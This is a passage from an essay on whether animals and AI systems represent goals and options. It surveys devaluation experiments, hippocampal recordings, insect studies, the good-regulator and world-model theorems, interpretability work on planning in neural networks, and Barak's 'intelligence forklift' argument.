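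Withholding the rewards doesn't stop this learning, since an unrewarded press lowers the lever's value just as much. But it has the same effect on a model-free rat whose pellets are still good. Researchers therefore have to compare the two groups to distinguish the two kinds of choice, because a fall in pressing during the test isn't enough by itself.

Balleine and Dickinson (2000), in *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain for food pellets and a sugary solution. Damage to the taste area of the cortex did not stop the rats learning either action, but it reduced how much devaluing a food affected their choices. This suggests that learning to do something for food and remembering how good the food is depend on partly different processes.

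A rat that switches to the chain represents outcomes, and it plans in a minimal sense, because it works out what each action would lead to before it acts. The model-free rat doesn't plan, but it may still represent its options. It stores a value for each action, that value can be wrong, and the rat would choose the neglected action if that action's stored value were higher. So failing a devaluation test is evidence that an animal doesn't represent outcomes, but not necessarily that it doesn't choose between options.

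Passing the test doesn't take much intelligence either. A device that stores a table of two actions, two foods and the foods' current values could pass, even though it couldn't adapt if someone moved the chain to the next room.

### Breaking the link between act and outcome

Contingency degradation tests the belief criterion. As *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes it, the animal first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then also delivers the food when the animal hasn't pressed. Suppose a pellet used to arrive in one of every 20 seconds in which the rat pressed and never at other times. If pellets now arrive just as often when the rat does nothing, pressing no longer makes a pellet more likely. Rats then press less, even though food follows a press as often as before.

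This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model-free rat could store a value for waiting as well as for pressing, learn that waiting is now rewarded, and press less without any belief about what pressing causes. A version with two actions and two foods is more convincing. Suppose pressing a lever earns pellets and pulling a chain earns another food. If only the pellets start arriving without any action, a rat that links each action to its own food should stop pressing the lever but keep pulling the chain, whereas a rat that merely found waiting more rewarding should do both less.

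In a harsher version, the action prevents the reward. Heyes and Dickinson show the record of one pigeon over 40 trials. A small light had always come before food, so the pigeon pecked at the light. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The light stopped predicting food, and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the light again, and the pecking resumed. The bird went through this cycle twice.

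The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position might still believe its approach brings food, because it gets food some of the time. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the food that restored the pecking came on trials when the bird had held back, so a bird learning the effects of its own actions would have learned to keep holding back. This is good evidence that the pigeon pecked because of the light's link with food and not because of a belief about pecking, though it isn't evidence about pigeons' other behavior.

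### What does a failure show?

An animal may fail a devaluation test because it is acting from habit, because it cannot act for the sake of outcomes, or because the test was poor.

Adams's rats illustrate habit. Those that failed the test after 500 presses were of the same strain as those that passed after 100, and had presumably pressed for the pellets at first. Their failure concerns one well-practised act, like a driver's absent-minded gear change. It does not show that the act was involuntary, because the test doesn't measure whether a rat could have stopped pressing if, say, the lever had begun to shock it. *Two kinds of purposive action* argues that no single model explains every purposive act, which leaves room for habits that are still, in some sense, things the animal does.

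A total incapacity is much harder to establish, because it takes repeated failures across different tasks, after little training, with rewards that have clearly lost their value. A single poor test can easily mislead, as Heyes and Dickinson illustrate with an example from Dickinson's work with Gerard Dawson. A rat that learned to work for both sugar solution and dry pellets while hungry will favour the sugar solution when thirsty only if it has previously tasted both while thirsty. A researcher who skipped that tasting would conclude that the rat was not acting on a desire, when it had not yet found out how good sugar solution is when one is thirsty.

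Research on people raises the same problem, since nobody doubts that people can act for the sake of outcomes. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had practised pressing keys for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack just after eating their fill of it, while people with one day's practice pressed less. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through longer training.

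| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Pressing pedals to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Pressing keys to earn coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Pressing keys for snacks, New York | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average |
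| Pressing keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses on average |

People responded less when the outcome no longer mattered to them. For example, when the experimenters disconnected the electrode on one wrist, responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the other wrist. Longer training did not reliably make people less sensitive to whether the outcome mattered in any of the five experiments, the last two of which closely copied Tricomi's procedure.

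De Wit and colleagues accept that still more training might have worked, and cite a diary study in which new everyday habits took 66 days to form on average. They also note that the test defines habit and outcome-sensitive control as opposites, so a person who keeps responding may have either a strong habit or weak outcome-sensitive control. A later experiment, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, did produce habits with longer training in a phone game. But the people who engaged most with the game, and so practised most, were more likely to stay sensitive to the outcome.

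Some people who appear to act from habit may just still want the reward. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, note that someone who is full of crisps may go on earning them to eat later. In their experiment, 107 students worked for money, and the researchers then announced that one of the two outcomes would now cost money. Training for one day or three made no difference to how much the students adjusted. The 36 students whom a statistical analysis identified as adjusting less than the rest also tended to rate the outcome that now cost money as more pleasant. The researchers found similar links when they reanalysed data from two earlier studies that used snacks.

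If the experimenter reduces the pellets' value only from 10 to 9, pressing the lever is still better than pulling the chain. A rat that predicts outcomes perfectly will therefore keep pressing, and its behavior will look habitual.

Breaking the link between action and reward has not proved a better test of habit in people. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues used a version in which responding prevented the reward, and it failed to detect habit induction (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, 2025).

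It is also uncertain whether habits are model-free choices. De Wit and colleagues review studies in which people who relied more on model-based learning in one task did better in a devaluation test, as expected, but their reliance on model-free learning was unrelated to their performance. In the phone experiment, people who relied more on model-free learning were more sensitive to the outcome, the opposite of the usual prediction. The two formulas are clear enough as descriptions of two ways of choosing, but we can't assume that every act that fails a devaluation test is a model-free choice.

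### Rats at the fork

In devaluation experiments, researchers infer what an animal knows only from its behavior. Recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, give more direct evidence of the options an animal represents. In rats, many hippocampal cells are "place cells", which each fire most when the rat is in one part of its surroundings. By recording many of these cells together, researchers can estimate which place they represent at any moment, which is sometimes somewhere other than the rat's current location.

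Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded CA3 neurons in rats at the choice points of T-shaped mazes. As a rat made its decision, the location these neurons represented swept forward down one path and then the other. The sweeps mostly ran ahead of the rat, so they were probably not just noise or fading memories of where it had just been. Johnson (2008) connected them with model-based learning, which needs information about places the animal can't currently sense.

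Rats can represent the paths ahead without stopping to deliberate. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that as rats moved through a maze, hippocampal activity could alternate between the two paths ahead, representing one path in each cycle of roughly 125 milliseconds. Robinson and Brandon (2021), in *Skipping ahead*, review evidence that the prefrontal cortex also represents future paths in alternate cycles.

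This is the best evidence that a nonhuman animal has inner states for two options before it takes one. The rat seems to represent the paths in turn, much as Hobbes's dog thinks of the meat and then of the whip. This evidence also avoids the averaging problem in the early recordings from monkeys with two targets, because the alternation is visible within a fraction of a second.

It is less certain that the rat uses these states to choose. Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths* reports that the alternation grew stronger as the rats neared the fork but did not appear to directly control which way they went. According to Nautilus' *In Brain Waves, Scientists See Neurons Juggle Possible Futures*, some cycles represented turning back, which the rat had no obvious need to consider. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* suggests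 that the hippocampus represents possibilities in general, not only what the animal expects to happen next. If so, it might supply options for other regions to evaluate, or it might represent possibilities that don't affect the choice.

Place cells may not represent outcomes. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* describes a maze in which two of four routes led to the same goal. If the cells had represented the goal, their activity at the start of those two routes should have matched. Instead, it depended on which route the rat was about to take. A rat might therefore represent its options as routes and represent the value of the food elsewhere in its brain.

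Replay needs even more caution as evidence of planning. When a rat pauses or rests, its place cells often fire in rapid sequences that trace paths through the maze. In 2021, Anna Gillespie and colleagues tested whether rats use these sequences to plan their next trip. The rats had to find which arm of a maze currently held a reward and keep returning to it until the reward moved. The sequences did not predict which arm the rat would visit next. They tended to represent places where the rat had found rewards before and places it hadn't visited for a while, which suggests that replay helps to preserve memories. This result doesn't weaken the evidence from the sweeps at the fork, which happen in a different brain state and at the moment of decision.

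Heyes and Dickinson would want more than recordings. They ask how anyone could know that a "cognitive map" means something to the animal, and not just to the scientist, unless it controls behaviour that makes sense given what the map represents. Rats meet this standard fairly well, because the same species that shows the sweeps also changes what it works for when a food goes bad. However, these findings come from different tasks. A stronger experiment would spoil the food at the end of one maze arm and test whether the sweeps down that arm change before the rat's behaviour does.

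### Crickets, spiders and flies

Insects pass part of the test. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* (Mizunami, 2021) describes experiments on crickets deprived of water for three days. The researchers held a scented piece of paper near a cricket's antennae and then gave the cricket a drop of water. After four pairings, thirsty crickets explored the source of that scent more than the source of another scent. The preference disappeared if they drank their fill before the researchers tested them. After four pairings a day for three days, the preference remained even in crickets that had drunk their fill.

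This closely resembles Adams's result with rats, but the number of pairings alone did not explain it. Crickets given twelve pairings in one day remained at least partly sensitive to being full, so the spacing of the training mattered too. Honeybees and fruit flies also respond less to a scent once the reward it predicts has lost its value.

None of these insects had to do anything to get the reward during training. The scent predicted water however the cricket behaved. The experiments bear on desire because they show that a response can depend on the current value of an expected outcome, but they did not test whether the cricket believed its own action would produce that outcome.

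An experimenter could easily mistake a bee's desire for habit. Asian Scientist's *Bumblebees Make ‘Yum’ And ‘Eww’ Faces, Study Finds* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made sugar less attractive by adding salt, or by offering it to bees that were nearly full. The bees almost always drank it, but they rarely made the expression that follows a good meal. A bee that kept working for salted sugar might therefore still want it.

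The jumping spider *Portia* can take the right route to a lure it no longer sees, but it may do so without comparing two plans before it sets off. Michael Tarsitano, who published such experiments with Robert Jackson in 1997, later worked with Richard Andrew to study where the spiders looked. A spider's gaze tended to follow a walkway outward from the prey and turn back when it met a gap. The spider therefore spent more and more of its time looking at the unbroken route, and might simply head for that one.

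The spider may already have chosen by the time it leaves its perch, so its success is better evidence that it represents a goal than that it represents two options.

Particular cells in the fruit fly brain seem to represent a goal. In papers published in 2024, Peter Mussells Pires and colleagues and, separately, Elena Westeinde and colleagues studied flies walking on a floating ball in a simulated scene. A fly often keeps to one direction for minutes at a time, and turns back to it if the experimenters rotate the scene. One group of brain cells tracks the direction the fly is facing, another holds the direction it is trying to go, and other cells compare the two and steer.

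In simplified form, the steering signal is proportional to sin(*g* − *h*), where *g* is the goal direction and *h* is the direction the fly is facing. If the goal is at 90° and the fly faces 60°, the signal is sin 30°, or 0.5, and the fly turns toward the goal. If it faces 150°, the signal is sin(−60°), about −0.87, and it turns in the opposite direction, more strongly, to get back to the goal. If it faces 270°, directly away from the goal, the signal is zero and the fly could keep going the wrong way. Westeinde and colleagues found cells that seem to solve this problem, because they are most active when the fly faces away from its goal and they make it turn more strongly.

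Mussells Pires and colleagues also stimulated the goal cells directly, and the flies turned to walk in directions that matched the position of the stimulation. The cells' activity stands for a direction, persists while the fly is facing elsewhere, and guides the fly because of the direction it stands for. It can presumably be wrong, if that direction no longer leads anywhere useful. The case that this activity represents a goal is therefore much stronger than the case for anything in *E. coli*.

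But the fly represents only one goal in these cells, and a direction of travel is a modest sort of outcome. The experiments do not show that the fly expects anything good to come from going that way. It could represent a goal and steer skilfully toward it, yet choose that goal by a process as simple as the competition between the frog's two groups of cells.

### Bumblebees and the ball

A bumblebee experiment published in June 2026 comes closest to testing an insect's belief about what its own action would achieve. Because it studied single bees, it also avoids the confusion between colony and individual in the dispute about ants. According to the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, the bees learned that a blue artificial flower held a reward. The researchers then moved the flower to the ceiling of a low arena, where a bee could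 reach it by rolling a ball underneath and climbing on top. Many bees did this without being trained to move the ball under the flower.

To rule out the possibility that a bee was simply pushing the ball toward something blue, the researchers used barriers to hide the flower from the bee when it began to move the ball. In the hardest version, the arena had two hidden compartments, and the bee had to get the ball into the one where it had earlier seen the flower. Mind Matters quotes a *Scientific American* report that 16 of 22 bees rolled the ball to the right place. If these bees were choosing between two compartments at random, 16 or more would succeed only about one time in 38.

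Some of the bees had more relevant experience than some descriptions suggest. According to the notes accompanying the dataset *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees*, some groups moved a ball out of the way to reach the reward during training. Those bees had already learned that moving a ball could lead to sugar, but not that they could use one as a step. The notes also list how often each bee inspected the compartments before and between its moves. Because of these inspections, a bee may have needed to remember the flower's position only briefly.

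The simplest remaining explanation is that the bee represents where the flower is and has some grasp that the ball can help it get there. This would be impressive means-ends reasoning for an animal with about a million neurons, and it meets the belief criterion at least as well as a rat's lever pressing does. It is unclear whether the behavior also meets the desire criterion. To test this, a researcher could teach the bees, away from the ball, that blue flowers now hold bitter quinine, and then return them to the arena with no reward in the flower. A bee that had been moving the ball to get sugar should now leave it alone. The arena could also hold a yellow flower that the bees still expected to contain sugar, with the ball between the two flowers, to rule out a general loss of interest.

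## Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

The bumblebee experiments suggest that one kind of insect represents where a hidden flower is. Since 1970, several researchers have tried to prove the more general claim that any system, whatever it is made of, must contain a model of its surroundings if it is good enough at controlling them. But a thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of the weather, and *E. coli* finds food with only a few seconds' record of its surroundings. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on what counts as "good enough" and "a model".

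### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these proofs comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that anyone who builds a successful regulator has to build a model, knowingly or not. They also hoped to give neuroscience a theoretical basis, since a brain that regulates its owner's chances of survival would have to model its environment.

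In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The wind and the bird's angle vary, and the hunter's brain has to compensate so that the outcome stays the same. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and a regulator is optimal if no other regulator could achieve lower entropy.

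The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator gives exactly one response to each state of the system. The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes.
2. The regulator could then shift some probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the two outcomes' probabilities more unequal.
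3. That would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal after all. In each state, then, all the responses an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome.
4. If several responses lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop all but one of them at no cost. What remains is a rule that assigns one response to each state.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* illustrates the theorem with a thermostat that measures the temperature outdoors. Suppose a room reaches 20°C in cold weather and 30°C in warm weather with the heater on, and 10°C and 20°C with it off. The only way to keep the outcome constant is to turn the heater on when it is cold and off when it is warm. Conant and Ashby would call this rule a model of the weather.

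The model required by the good regulator theorem can be as simple as a wire from an outdoor sensor to a switch. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the AI researcher John Wentworth (2021) calls the title and summary of the theorem's original paper perhaps "the most misleading" he has seen in mathematics. He points out that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the state of the system, so a device that merely copied its input would count as a model. The regulator can even respond the same way to every state. A shutter that is always closed keeps a room dark in all weathers, so it would count as a model of the weather under the theorem.

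Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators are not models, though they regard these as needlessly complex. Their measure of success is also odd. They count lower entropy in the outcomes as better, so a hunter who missed every pheasant would get a perfect score of zero.

### When memory forces a model

Wentworth describes conditions under which a regulator would have to store a model. Suppose a driver studies a map, puts it away, and only then learns where to go. The driver can remember just "left, then second right" if the destination is always the same, but has to remember everything on the map that might affect a route if it could be any town.

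In Wentworth's version of the theorem, the regulator must make the best possible decisions, receive its information in at least two stages, and store as little as it can in between. The later information must also determine which of many problems the regulator faces. If two early observations support different conclusions about the world, at least one of those problems must have a different best answer depending on which conclusion is right.

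Under these conditions, the regulator's memory must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the possible states of the world, given its first observations. This is a model in the ordinary sense, and the regulator needs it because its task is still unknown. The weakness of the result is that it assumes perfect decisions and a memory that stores nothing unnecessary, and no animal meets either condition.

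### The world-model theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for agents that make mistakes in *General agents contain world models*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for video generators and learned simulators as well as for models that predict the effects of actions. Richens and colleagues mean a set of approximately correct probabilities that a given action, taken in a given state, will lead to each possible next state.

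The agent operates in an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. It can get from any state to any other, the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes, and the agent always sees which state it is in. It chooses actions based on the goal it is given and what has happened so far. The simplest goals are to be in some state now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these simple goals, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault.

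The agent does not have to be perfect. It has to satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

If δ is 0.2, the agent's chance of reaching any goal up to depth *n* must be at least 80 per cent of the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues make no assumption about how the agent works or learned. They prove that anyone who can give it goals and watch its first moves can work out the transition probabilities.

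### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. An investigator who does not know this figure and cannot look inside the robot gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can ring a bell and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most *k* times. Or it can flash a lamp and then push ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than *k* times. The robot cannot influence how many pushes open the door, so its only decision is which alternative to choose, and its first move reveals that choice.

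| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Lamp |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Lamp |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Bell |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Bell |

As the investigator raises *k*, a perfect robot switches from the lamp to the bell at 7. Dividing 7 by the 10 pushes gives an estimate of 0.7. The estimate is exact only because the true probability is a whole number of tenths. If the door opened on 73 per cent of pushes, the robot would still switch at 7, and the estimate would be off by 0.03.

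A worse robot's choices give a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the robot may take the worse bet whenever its chance of winning is at least half that of the better one, which is true when *k* is 6 or 7. The robot could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error for a true probability *p* is never more than

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

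Each push adds two steps to the goal, one to get to the door and push it and one for the result, and the first move adds another. Ten pushes therefore make a goal of depth 21. For the sticky door, the formula gives these limits:

| Pushes | Goal depth | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

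In the last column, an agent that maintains only a tenth of the best possible chance of success across goals of 2,001 steps must still have the door's probability right to within 0.05. Longer goals require a better model because small errors about the door matter more over many pushes. But the agent can remain ignorant of rare events, since they hardly affect which bet is better.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. After the agent had learned from 500 random steps, the recovered probabilities were wrong by 0.155 on average, even with goals of depth 600. After 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.031. The method worked even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem does not allow. But the agent chose its actions by consulting a model that the researchers had built into it. The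 experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour, but not whether agents without a built-in model acquire one.

### Why one-step goals need no model

The result changes if every goal concerns only the next step. Suppose a red button and a blue button can each light a lamp, and the agent's goal is to light it on the next press. The agent needs to know only which button is more likely to work. It should press red whether the probabilities for red and blue are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

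Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can infer anything about the size of any single transition probability from the choices of an agent that is perfect at one-step goals. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities of those effects.

Such an agent still has some information about the world, since its choices rank the buttons correctly. A rat that chooses by stored values has roughly the same kind of information. The ranking can guide the agent only while its goal stays the same, whereas a set of probabilities would let it work out how to pursue a new goal.

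An agent that only ever has one goal need not have a model, even if that goal is long. The investigator learned about the door by changing the goal and watching the robot's first move change. *E. coli* has climbed gradients for a very long time, but the theorem does not apply to it because nobody can give it a different goal.

### Agents that guess or cannot see

The original proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and can see everything relevant. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions but needs a stricter regret bound, with δ below a half. An agent that chose between each pair of bets by tossing a coin would take the better one half the time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals, each with two alternative sequences of steps, are enough to recover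 the probabilities.

The theorem holds even for an agent that cannot see. With no time limit, a blind robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it, so wandering is as good a method as any, though the robot might never find out that it had reached its goal. Its only intelligent decision is the first one, between the bell and the lamp. To choose well, it has to know how often the door opens.

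Cifuentes accepts that this is strange and suggests that the result might fail if the agent lost something by taking longer. A blind agent would also need no model if its goals concerned only what it observed. The proof therefore depends on the goals being about the world itself, including parts the agent never sees.

### Interpreting a model or containing one

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a more general but much weaker result in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Whenever a system keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses.

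Suppose, for example, that a room warms by one degree a minute while the heater is on and cools at the same rate while it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room falls to 19°C and off when it rises to 21°C. Once this cycle has begun, only four combinations of heater state and temperature occur: on at 19°C, on at 20°C, off at 21°C and off at 20°C. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19°C or 20°C whenever the heater is on, and at 20°C or 21°C whenever it is off.

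These beliefs also change as they should. If the heater is on and the room is at 19°C or 20°C, a minute later it must be at 20°C or 21°C. If the sensor then reads 21°C, the thermostat turns the heater off, and the observer credits it with a belief that fits the reading. If the sensor reads 20°C, the heater stays on, and the thermostat's belief is vaguer than it could be but still true. Virgo and colleagues allow this because an agent may forget what it doesn't need.

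The same theorem applies to a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer must therefore always attribute the same belief to it, roughly that everything is within acceptable limits. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial. They place a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. They hold that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, and that a different observer might attribute different ones, although the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

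An observer can interpret a system as having a model without the system containing one. The thermostat's two states arguably represent whether the room is cool or warm, since they control the heater and can be wrong, as when someone holds an ice cube against the sensor. But nothing in the thermostat represents the fact that the heater warms the room by a degree a minute, which is also part of the observer's interpretation. This is why the thermostat could not adapt if the heater began to cool the room.

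The agent that Richens and colleagues describe is different because its makeup must depend on how the world works. If the door became stickier and the agent stayed competent, its choices between bell and lamp would have to change, so something inside it would have to change too. Richens and colleagues say the theorem proves only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or knows what it contains.

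In principle, a huge table that listed the right move for every goal would satisfy the theorem. No single entry would represent the door's 70 per cent chance of opening, although an investigator could calculate it from many entries. But the number of goals grows so fast with depth that such a table is impossible in practice. By Cifuentes's formula, a world with two states and two actions has more than 10⁷⁷ goals of depth two. An agent of realistic size has to work out its moves from something more compact, and a record of what each action leads to is the obvious candidate. Wentworth built the same need for compactness into his theorem by penalising the use of memory. This need is a good reason to expect a broadly capable agent to contain a real model, though it doesn't prove that the agent does.

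### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Researchers can test that expectation by looking inside trained networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes around a small walled grid onto four targets. A careless push can leave a box stuck for good, so planning ahead helps. The network had no built-in model of the game or procedure for searching through moves. It learned from rewards over 250 million steps of play.

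Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They looked for each in turn.

The first test used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square on the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off it, and in which direction. Both were far more accurate than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed most of what these predictions required.

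When Bush and colleagues drew these predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths often grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one example, the network began with an obvious route, detected that it was blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. The plans often contained mistakes, such as a missing arrow.

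A probe can find information that a network never uses, just as a mechanic can tell an engine's speed from its noise even though the noise doesn't turn the wheels. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the activity that encoded the plan, and the network formed and carried out plans that the researchers had chosen. This intervention is the most important part of the study, since it shows that the plans guide behaviour because of what they represent. No comparable intervention supports interpreting a doorstop as having beliefs.

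The network is "model-free" only in the sense that its designers did not give it a model. It does not simply choose by stored values, as the model-free rat does. The result is a little unexpected, because the network has only one goal, and the world-model theorem does not cover such agents. But every puzzle has a different layout, and a routine that solves one will fail on the next. This variety may have made a model necessary, as a variety of goals does in the theorem.

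A related theorem supports this explanation. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Richens and colleagues, who cite the proof, argue that such adaptation takes more knowledge than handling many goals in one environment. An agent could know how often a falling barometer goes with a storm, and plan well around both, without knowing whether one causes the other. It would need that causal knowledge to keep planning well if someone tampered with the barometer.

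### Rhymes and mazes

Language models also show signs of planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". They found that before the model wrote any of the second line, it had internal activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it". The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

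This comes close to the minimum that representing options requires. The model had states for two possible endings before it produced either, and it used the second when the first was no longer available, like the squirrel whose branch breaks. In one respect this is better evidence than the recordings from rats at a fork, because the researchers could remove one option and see what happened.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had less success with a similar method. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. Its moves were less accurate in larger and more maze-like grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

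When the model needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When the key opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode the goal it had been given.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly, and usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Among moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent were right on the reconstructed one. They take this as evidence that many of the model's errors came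 from an imprecise internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

That conclusion needs a stronger comparison. In an open grid, two of the four moves often lead toward the goal, so a mistaken move will often be correct on some other map by chance. The model's moves also matched the real grid more often than the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues get a better match by allowing several possible positions for the model and its goal, but this also makes almost any move more likely to count as optimal.

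Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once.

| What the probe had to get right | Before the model reasoned | After it reasoned | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |

Reasoning seems to have strengthened the model's representation of its next move but weakened that of its longer plans. The map probe's accuracy also fell from 75 to 60 per cent after reasoning. Random guessing is easy to beat over five moves, though, because paths tend to continue in the same direction.

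The interventions were the weakest part of the study. Replacing the model's internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers replaced it in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its answer. Replacing everything the model computes about the text of a grid is close to showing it a different grid. So the study shows that information about the maze and the route is present in the model, but not yet that this information guides its moves. The model may have had little need for an accurate inner map, because it could reread the grid before every move, as Brooks recommended for robots.

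### How broad and narrow competence differ

An agent with one goal and steady surroundings can be very good at reaching that goal without a model of how the world works. These theorems don't show that the bacterium or the thermostat needs a model, except in a sense so trivial that a doorstop has one too. An agent that can take on many different goals, each with many steps, must encode what its actions lead to, and must do so more accurately as the goals get longer. Agents between these extremes, such as the Sokoban player, may or may not need a model, and researchers have to look inside them to find out.

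The world-model theorem suggests that the two parts of intelligence, modelling a situation and finding means to ends in it, are linked, because anything that can find means to enough different ends must also encode a model. So the ability to pursue almost any goal is a kind of agency that requires something close to intelligence. But most animals pursue only a few goals, and the theorem gives no reason to think that they therefore have less of a will.

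The theorem also doesn't cover where goals come from. Its agent receives every goal from someone else, and the proof would still hold if the agent did nothing until it received one.

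## Does high intelligence make an AI system an agent?

The agent in the world-model theorem could do nothing until someone gave it a goal. Natural selection is unlikely to produce such a creature, but an engineer can build one and let its users do the acting. Designed systems are therefore the best place to look for a counterexample to the sufficiency claim, that anything intelligent enough has volition.

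### The intelligence forklift

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, Boaz Barak compares intelligence with physical strength to argue that language models could be highly intelligent without being agents. Barak is much weaker than Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300-kilogram yoke, but he is stronger than she is when he drives a forklift. If we judge strength by what it lets people do, it belongs to the driver and the machine together. The forklift supplies most of the strength, and the driver decides what to lift.

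Developers first train a GPT (generative pretrained transformer), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, to predict how a piece of text continues. Barak argues that this task covers a huge range of problems, because people can write a problem down and let the model continue with the solution. Given a year's physics papers, a good enough predictor could write the next one. The predictor could become arbitrarily intelligent and still be a tool that others use to solve problems. The user might be a person, or an AI agent that developers have made from the predictor through further training or instructions.

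In the comments on *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, Barak estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computation behind a chatbot goes into the predictor. He also argued that developers can adjust a model trillions of times by comparing its predictions with existing text, but could not practically have it take trillions of actions and wait for the results. He concluded that most of an AI agent's intelligence comes from the predictor, which is not itself an agent. Since many agents can share the same predictor, he thought several competing agents were more likely than a single dominant one, though not necessarily safer.

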